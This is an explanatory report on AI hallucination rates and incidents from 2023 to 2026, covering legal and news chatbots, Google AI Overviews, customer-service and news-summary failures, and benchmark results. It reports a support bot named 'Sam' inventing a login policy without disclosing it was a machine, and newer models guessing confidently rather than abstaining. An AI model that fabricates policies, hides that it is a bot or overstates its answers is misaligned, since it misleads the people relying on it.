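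The three tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% of the queries accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer or left out its sources on more than 60% of the queries, which makes its relatively low hallucination rate less impressive.

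One of the errors closely resembles the glue answer. Lexis+ AI described a legal test from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, an abortion case that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited a real case, still in force, that described the old test. The system had found a relevant document and repeated its description of the law, which had since changed.

The researchers also asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned a real decision by a different judge. Because the link worked, the citation still met LexisNexis's narrow definition of "hallucination-free".

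These results are a single measurement from the first half of 2024, so they can't show a trend. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. UNC Law Library was still citing the 17% to 33% range in June 2026, when the products it described were two years old.

### News questions

NewsGuard, which Crovitz co-runs, has repeated its test of chatbots often enough to show a change, which it reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Its staff put ten false claims circulating in the news to ten leading chatbots. They word each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it.

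| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled, but the share of correct ones also rose, because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. In 2024, 26% of the answers they gave repeated the false claim (18 out of 69). If they had started answering everything and been wrong at the same rate, the share of false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%, which is about half of the actual increase.

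The chatbots were also wrong more often when they did answer. NewsGuard blamed web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events had begun to look them up, and some of the pages they found were propaganda written to turn up in searches. Golebiewski and boyd had warned about this kind of manipulation in 2018. But NewsGuard changes the false claims it tests as the news changes, and it uses only ten, so the 2025 set may just have been harder. The questions are also adversarial by design, so the 35% figure doesn't estimate the error rate for ordinary news questions.

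The BBC's studies used more typical questions. For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. Its journalists judged the answers and found significant problems in 51%. The assistants introduced factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited BBC material, and 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

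The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union then organised a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists judged about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst by a wide margin, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

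The 51% and 45% figures are not directly comparable, because the second study used different questions and many more broadcasters. The BBC's own portion of the second study is closer to the original test, and there the share fell from 51% to 37%. That portion also used new questions, but the drop suggests that the assistants improved over a few months in 2025. The measure includes missing context and weak sources as well as false statements.

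NewsGuard's rate rose while the BBC's fell. Both findings can be right, because a chatbot may get better at summarising respectable news sites and still repeat a false story that those sites have not covered.

### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that measures only how faithful models' summaries are to their source. The company gives each model a document, asks for a summary using only that document, and has another model check whether the document supports the summary. It does not check whether the document is true, so the leaderboard would not penalise a model for accurately summarising Fucksmith's Reddit comment about putting glue on pizza.

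Rates fell on the original leaderboard, which used about 1,000 short documents. In late 2023, GPT-4 had an unsupported statement in about 3% of its summaries. By spring 2025, the best model, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, had one in 0.7%. Vectara changed the checking model during that time, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with a harder set of more than 7,700, many of them much longer. Hallucination rates rose at once, with GPT-5 and several other reasoning models above 10%. The low rates of early 2025 applied to short, easy documents, and a legal opinion or a company's accounts can be far longer. The new figures can't be compared with the old ones, so the rise doesn't mean that models had become less faithful.

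### AI Overviews in 2026

By 2026, Overviews reached more than two billion people, and several groups had tested them on a large scale. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi searched Google using questions from SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the results for 1,609 Overviews written by Gemini 3. About 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim.

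Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, and 158 questions produced usable results both times. On these, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%. But the share of Overviews that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The second change is too large to put down to chance easily, whereas the first amounts to about eight answers. (The Decoder gave 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's account they are shares of all 158.)

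Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions do not resemble what people search for, and said it prefers its own corrected version. Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. He did not really answer the point about what people search for, and SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult.

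Xu and colleagues used real queries and got a much lower figure for unsupported claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) looked only at health in *Does the Citation Matter?* and got a higher one.

| | Webb | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | early 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | SimpleQA | trending searches | health questions written to test chatbots |
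| Overviews checked | 1,609 | 7,491 | 3,474 |
| Where support had to appear | in the passages Google linked to | anywhere in any cited page | in a page cited for that statement |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% | about 43% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the fourth row. Webb marks a claim as unsupported if the evidence is two paragraphs below the linked passage, but acknowledges that Google may give the model more text than it links to. Xu and colleagues accept evidence from anywhere in any source, which is more generous to Google but less useful to a reader trying to check one sentence.

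Even the 11% may be too high. Xu and colleagues could not check social media pages, and they estimate that the rate would be 5.3% if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them. Some of the remaining errors were weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers fetched the page. However, 2.7% of all claims contradicted a source that the Overview cited.

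The 43% is also an estimate. Agnoli and colleagues used software that found no support for 53% of the statements it could check. Because the software was stricter than human readers, they adjusted the figure down to 43%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 55%. A further 21% of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no source.

These studies used different questions and methods, so together they do not establish whether Overviews became more or less faithful during 2026. Oumi's set of 158 questions is the only measurement that was repeated, and accuracy on it rose while support fell.

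### Health answers

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving false and misleading health information. Experts called the answers about liver function tests "dangerous" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). According to Storyboard18, Overviews listed normal ranges without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with a serious liver problem could have concluded that their results were fine.

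Google removed the Overviews for two of the queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that neither query still produced one. These removals look very much like individual fixes, although Reid wrote in 2024 that Google doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one".

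A list of ranges can be faithful to its source and still mislead by leaving things out. Larger studies suggest this is common. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined the answers to 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. The Overviews were highly relevant, but only 11% contained medical safeguards.

Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to mark Google's AI Overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content rather than false statements. The marking was somewhat unfair to Overviews because the doctors wrote the criteria for longer answers.

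More outright errors turned up when the doctors had named specific ones to look for. On a general check for incorrect information, 93% of the Overviews passed, but on the 2,065 questions for which the doctors had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the Overviews made at least one such claim. A general check can easily miss an error that only a specialist would think to look for. Overviews did much better on emergencies, sending people for care with the right urgency 95% of the time.

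Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether health Overviews that were better supported by their sources were more accurate. They found practically no relationship (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Overviews that cited no sources scored 40% on accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 39% for those that cited some.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest several explanations. The web pages may be out of date or lack consensus advice, in which case following them closely would not help. Gemini may be relying mostly on its training data, although Google says Overviews are not simply generated from it. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Asking Gemini the same questions with and without search would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

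## Chatbots and AI text that misinformed customers and readers, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, several organisations besides Google got into trouble for issuing false AI-generated text under their own names. An airline and a software company misinformed customers about their own policies. Apple sent out false news headlines, two newspapers recommended books that did not exist, and a consultancy gave the Australian government a report with invented references.

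### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" should apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

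Air Canada had no such rule. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to another page on the airline's website that ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund six days after the first purchase. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund, so Moffatt took the airline to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

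Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He added that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

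Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (His arithmetic contains two slips of C$10, both at Moffatt's expense. By his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The ruling is a modest precedent. It isn't a court decision, as Business Law Today points out, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

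The case may not involve an AI hallucination, though it often appears in lists of them. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Many customer-service chatbots then returned answers prewritten by people. If this one did, an employee made the mistake. Rivers did not need to settle the question, because he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

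### Why Moffatt won and Walters lost

In May 2025 a court in Georgia reached the opposite result in a case that certainly involved a hallucination. Two years earlier a journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise an online legal complaint in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, was suing Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT instead described the complaint as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case, of fraud and embezzlement. The summary has so little in common with the real complaint that ChatGPT presumably wrote it without reading the complaint.

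Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court refused to dismiss the claim in January 2024, according to a brief in the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but Judge Tracie Cason later ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone.

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Walters v. OpenAI |
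|---|---|---|
| Subject of the false statement | The company's own refund rule | A man outside the conversation |
| Who read it | The person who later sued | A journalist |
| What the reader did | Bought two tickets | Checked the complaint and published nothing |
| Warning to the reader | None that the ruling mentions, only a link to the correct page | Repeated warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong |
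| Outcome | C$812.02 for the customer | Judgment for OpenAI |

The most important difference is who relied on the statement. Moffatt read it, believed it and lost money as a result. Walters sued for defamation, which concerns a statement's effect on someone's reputation among other people. The only reader in his case was Riehl, and Walters could not show that Riehl had believed the statement. A law blog's account, *Walters v. OpenAI*, adds that Riehl recognised the error and checked the actual complaint.

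OpenAI's disclaimers mattered because they affected what a reader could reasonably believe. Cason found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her conclusion that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact. Moffatt had no comparable reason for doubt, since Rivers found that a customer could not have known that one section of the website was accurate and another was not.

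A disclaimer might have helped Air Canada by weakening the finding that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. But a grieving customer can't tell from a notice that the chatbot "may make mistakes" which sentence is wrong, and Rivers had already rejected the idea that customers should double-check the site. A term in the contract might have worked better. Air Canada argued that its tariff (the conditions of carriage) protected it, but it never gave Rivers the relevant text, so he could not consider the argument properly.

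Walters also does not establish that a disclaimer always protects the company. Riehl was close to an ideal reader for OpenAI because he was a journalist who could look up the complaint and did. If he had believed the summary and published it, this part of OpenAI's defence would have been much weaker.

Walters would still have had to prove fault. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that he was a nationally known public figure. In American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman reads the opinion as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have acted with actual malice. He also notes that Cason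 refused to hold a developer liable merely because its model hallucinates. Goldman considers the suit "bogus" but dislikes the opinion's references to industry standards, which he warns could lead to expensive arguments in later cases over what the industry is and what its standards are.

Air Canada, by contrast, gave no evidence that it had taken any care over its chatbot. An employee represented the airline, and its defence consisted mostly of assertions. A better-prepared company might have lost anyway, but the tribunal in Moffatt did not decide how much care would have been enough.

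### Cursor's login policy

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, some users were logged out when they switched devices. One asked customer support why and got an email from "Sam". eWeek quotes the email as saying that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was a bot. In *A customer support AI went rogue*, Sharon Goldman (2025) reported that the story spread quickly among programmers, many of whom work on several machines, and that some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

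This is a much clearer example of fabrication than Air Canada's refund rule. The user had described a real problem, and the company was still looking for the cause, so support should have said it didn't know yet. The bot instead made up the kind of explanation that software companies often give. Customers would have found it hard to doubt, since companies do limit subscriptions to one device and the email came from a sender with a human name. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a machine.

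Anyone at Anysphere who knew the login rules could have caught the error by reading the email before it went out. The error inconvenienced customers and lost the company some of their business, though nobody has published how much. A customer who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email would have had a complaint very similar to Moffatt's, since the false statement was about the company's own terms and came through its own support channel.

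### Apple's news alerts

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer iPhones, could condense a group of notifications into one, so its summaries reached people who had not asked a question. In December 2024, within days of its British launch, it combined three BBC News alerts into a notification that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC noted that the rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

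A similar summary of New York Times alerts in November read "Netanyahu arrested", but the story was that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not independently verify a screenshot of the summary. In early January, another summary reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence summaries are still screwing up headlines* explained that he had only played his semi-final. Another summary reported that the "Brazilian tennis player" Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was apparently about a different player, who is Brazilian.

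These were failures of faithfulness. Google's glue answer repeated a bad source accurately, whereas Apple's software had good sources and changed their meaning.

The BBC could not prevent the errors, because its journalists never saw the summaries before readers did. Apple's staff probably didn't either, since Willison (2024) understood that a small model with three billion parameters wrote them on the phone itself. Only readers could check a summary against the article, but the feature existed partly to save them from opening it. The errors misinformed readers and hurt the BBC's reputation, since the false headline appeared to come from the BBC.

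In a statement quoted by the Jersey Evening Post's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts*, Apple first said that the features were still in beta and that an update would "further clarify" when a text was a summary. Critics said this didn't go far enough. Later in January, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized those for other apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

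The news summaries came back that summer in a test version of iOS 26, the next iPhone operating system. This time the settings included a red warning, quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Apple disclosed the feature's weakness to users turning it on, but left them to check the summaries. *AI summaries reactivated*, from the German outlet heise online, soon reported more strange summaries.

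### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times included a summer reading list in a special section called "Heat Index", which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fortune (2025) reported that more than half of the books on the list did not exist. One was *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende, a real novelist who has written no such book.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, admitted to 404 Media that he had used AI to compile the list and had not checked the result. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the article that broke the story. A search of any library catalogue or online bookshop would have revealed the invented titles.

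Others besides Buscaglia could have checked the section. He wrote for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI. The Sun-Times bought the section, and nobody at its owner, Chicago Public Media, reviewed it. Victor Lim, the owner's head of marketing, said it had not historically reviewed such inserts, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each organisation assumed that the one before it had checked the content, much as Peter LoDuca signed Steven Schwartz's court filing in Mata v. Avianca without looking up the cases.

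Readers could not tell where the section came from. The list had no byline, and the section's cover carried only the newspaper's name and the title, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out. Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, said it was "unacceptable" that the content was inaccurate and that the paper had not made clear that outsiders produced it. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reports that the paper did not charge subscribers for that edition. King Features dropped Buscaglia. In an email quoted in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he took all the blame, although the companies that sold and printed his work had not read it first.

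### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consultancy Deloitte made a similar mistake in a far more expensive report. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid it about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a Federal Court judgment.

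In October the department published a corrected version, disclosing that Deloitte had used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. That may well be true, but a reader of the first version could not have told which of its supporting evidence was real. Deloitte's reviewers could have looked up the references before delivery, and the department could have done so before publication.

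### Publication without a check

In all five cases, no one fact-checked the false text before it reached the public, and outsiders exposed the error. Cursor, Apple and Air Canada used software that sent text to readers without an employee reviewing it first. Reviewing every reply would have removed most of the reason for automating them, so the lack of review was part of the design.

The newspapers and Deloitte have less of an excuse because they had time before publication and people whose job was to review the work. As with invented court decisions, reviewers could usually have exposed the invented books and references with a single search, without understanding language models.

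Labels can't fully replace this work. Italicizing a summary or adding a red warning gives readers a reason to doubt the text, which may help the company in court, as it helped OpenAI against Walters. But readers who are told that any headline might be wrong still have to open every article to find out which ones are wrong.

### What a better model would have prevented

A better model alone would probably have prevented most of Apple's errors. The correct information was in the alerts, and larger models seldom make mistakes like turning "arrest warrant" into "arrested". But the best model on Vectara's short documents still had an error rate of 0.7%. At that rate, a million summaries a day would include 7,000 faulty ones, so Apple could not have met the demand from Reporters Without Borders for "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. A larger model might also have been too big to run on a phone.

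The reading list is the other good candidate. A newer model with web search would probably have found enough real novels to recommend, though it might still have described some of them wrongly.

Deloitte's case is less promising because a long report gives a model many more chances to make mistakes. GPT-5.1 came out after the scandal, but if it made errors at the rate Liu and colleagues found in its legal citations, a report with 100 references would still contain six or seven bad ones. Academic references may be easier or harder to get right than court cases, but a single invented source is enough to embarrass a consultancy.

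No model could have identified the cause of a bug that Cursor had not yet found, so its bot would have done better only if it had been more likely to abstain or pass the question to a person. If Air Canada's chatbot was returning a prewritten answer, the remedy was to correct that answer.

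## Measured hallucination rates from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Closed-book tests, in which a model can't look anything up, give the clearest hallucination rates because they rule out errors copied from retrieved web pages. On most of these tests, the leading models of 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than those of 2024 and 2025. But the decline was uneven, and some newer models were more likely than their predecessors to guess when they didn't have the right answer.

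### How a closed-book test works

A researcher sends the model a question that has one short answer, then compares the reply with a reference answer. When there are thousands of questions, a second model usually makes the comparison.

AA-Omniscience, the 6,000-question test by Jackson and colleagues, sorts replies into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. A reply of "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

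The test gives a hedged guess neither credit nor a penalty, even if the guess includes the right answer. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet. The test is therefore close to the strict definition that Kim and colleagues prefer, in which only confident errors are hallucinations.

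These counts give the two rates from the first section. The error rate is the share of all questions that the model answered incorrectly. The conditional hallucination rate is incorrect answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, which here include partial answers and abstentions. The counts also give accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and the AA-Omniscience index, which is correct answers minus incorrect answers, per 100 questions.

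Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 40%, its error rate is 30%, its conditional hallucination rate is 50% (30 out of 60) and its index is 10.

The term "hallucination rate" can mislead. Jackson and colleagues use it for the conditional rate, while OpenAI almost certainly uses it for the error rate in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. A rate of 50% on one company's chart can therefore mean something very different from 50% on another's.

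### Abstention on SimpleQA

In its September 2025 post on hallucinations, OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are derived from them.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
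| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | −51 | −4 |
| Share of its answers that were right | 24% | 46% |

The two models have nearly the same accuracy, but the newer one gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often.

The last row matters because a model could reduce its errors just by declining questions at random. If o4-mini had randomly declined half of the questions, it would have got about 12% right, and only a quarter of its answers would still have been correct. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half and got 22% right. Unless it had also learned a lot more facts, it must have been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline, although more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

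### OpenAI's figures from GPT-4 to o3

In March 2023, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual responses. An error rate cannot be calculated from this figure because it does not distinguish between giving a false answer and declining to answer.

In February 2025, OpenAI published SimpleQA results for GPT-4.5. The model got 62.5% of the questions right and 37.1% wrong, compared with 38.2% and 61.8% for GPT-4o. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 100%, so both models answered nearly every question. GPT-4.5's lower error rate therefore came from giving more correct answers rather than from declining to answer more often.

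Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported worse numbers. It compared the two new reasoning models with an older one, o1, on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. The third and fourth rows are again calculated from OpenAI's figures, assuming that its "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
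|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| PersonQA: neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| PersonQA: conditional hallucination rate | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3's error rate was twice o1's, and o4-mini's was three times o1's. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more right answers as well as more wrong ones, but wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause.

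The observation about o3 fits the numbers. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A developer who looks only at accuracy would consider this an improvement, even though it is worse for anyone who relies on the answers. The numbers don't explain why o3 made more claims. An obvious possible explanation is training that rewards right answers and never rewards "I don't know", though OpenAI did not name it.

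The explanation that o4-mini has less knowledge is also incomplete. It accounts for the model's lower accuracy, but a model with less knowledge could also decline to answer more often. Instead, o4-mini attempted about 84 questions in 100, compared with o1's 63, and answered fewer correctly.

These two releases are the clearest break in the downward trend. The rise was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 already guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, but o3 also did considerably worse there than GPT-4.5. The increase on PersonQA is too large to be measurement variation, though smaller differences could be. For example, OpenAI reported in April that o4-mini answered 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, but in September it reported 24% and 75%.

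### OpenAI's figures from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a different kind of test, which counted false claims in the model's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts when it could search the web. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o, and that 44% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error. Because most responses make several claims, the share of responses with at least one error would normally be higher than 9.6%, although the article takes that figure to mean that about one response in ten could contain a hallucination.

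OpenAI reported that 7.3% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5 contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 5.8% for GPT-5.2. The small increase for GPT-5.1 agrees with the legal drafting test by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.1 invented more citations than the best GPT-4o model.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for the model, released that April, on chats in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

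In a hypothetical answer with ten claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 40%. If the first figure means 23% fewer wrong claims, the chance per claim falls to 3.85%. But if the answer also grows to 12 or 13 claims, the chance of at least one error is still about 39%. A modest increase in length therefore cancels most of the improvement for a reader who needs the whole answer to be right, though a reader looking for one particular fact still gets the full benefit.

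OpenAI also estimated how often GPT-5.5 would deceive users in ordinary chats, and found a possible rise in a category called "fabricated facts". It suspected a false alarm, because its software strips personal details from the chats before testing, which might make some true statements look invented. It said it would investigate. GPT-5.5 is therefore only a possible exception to the trend.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published for the September 2026 release, reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, on the same kind of flagged chats. Astra was also less likely to repeat the exact error a user had reported. The improvement was largest when the model had little time to reason.

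OpenAI warns that error rates on these chats are much higher than in normal use. The comparison between models may also be unfair to the older one. If two models are wrong equally often but on different questions, and testers give both of them chats in which the first went wrong, the second will look far more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse), saying that older models are expected to do worse on prompts designed to defeat them. The same reasoning applies to hallucinations if some of the flagged chats came from GPT-5.6 Sol or models like it. Astra may still be much more accurate, but these chats likely exaggerate the difference.

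A table on OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination" benchmark. The benchmark apparently tests for false statements about the model's own abilities, since the accompanying text says Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent what it can do. The 4.2% figure is not the rate at which Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

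The most recent figures are for a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, whose card is listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* as an addendum to Astra's. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that its factual error rate on OpenAI's internal benchmarks was 16.7%, down from 53.6%, and that it still failed on about one response in six at low reasoning effort. An initial rate above 50% suggests that these questions were also chosen to be difficult, so neither figure is a good guide to error rates in ordinary use.

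Multiplying these improvements together would not give a valid total since 2023, because OpenAI changed the questions, the unit of counting and the comparison model several times, and for some releases it compared only neighbouring models.

### Fewer wrong answers but more guessing

AA-Omniscience avoids some of these problems because Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, tests models from all the main developers itself and used the same questions from November 2025 until it revised them in October 2026.

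At the start of that period, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5, on its "high" reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a conditional hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 39 correctly and about 49 incorrectly (81% of the remaining 61).

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 on its "xhigh" setting had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. The index is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. It answered wrongly on 86% of the 43 questions it did not get right.

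Wrong answers fell from 49 to 37 per 100, while the conditional rate rose from 81% to 86%. As in the first section's made-up example, a company could cite the falling error rate, while a critic could cite the rising conditional rate.

The same method works for any model with a published accuracy and index. In the table, GPT-5's index and the last two columns are calculated, and rounding could change the conditional rates by a few points.

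| Model | Tested by | Right, per 100 | Index | Wrong, per 100 | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39 | −10 | 49 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 4.8 | 31 | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56 | 16 | 40 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 33 | 22 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57 | 20 | 37 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 65 | 43 | 22 | 63% |
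| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 43 | 24 | 73% |

The calculated rate for Claude 4.1 Opus agrees well with the 48% that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch. (A copy of Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard from March 2026 lists the reasoning version of this model at 0%, which is almost certainly an error.)

Anthropic's models show the same pattern as OpenAI's, but more strongly. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 31 to 24 per 100, but the conditional rate rose from 49% to 73%. At the older model's conditional rate, Fable 5.1 would have given about 16 wrong answers per 100.

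Google's models moved in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 than Gemini 3 Pro. More knowledge can't explain this, because accuracy stayed almost the same and did not rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained or answered partially on many questions that Gemini 3 Pro had got wrong.

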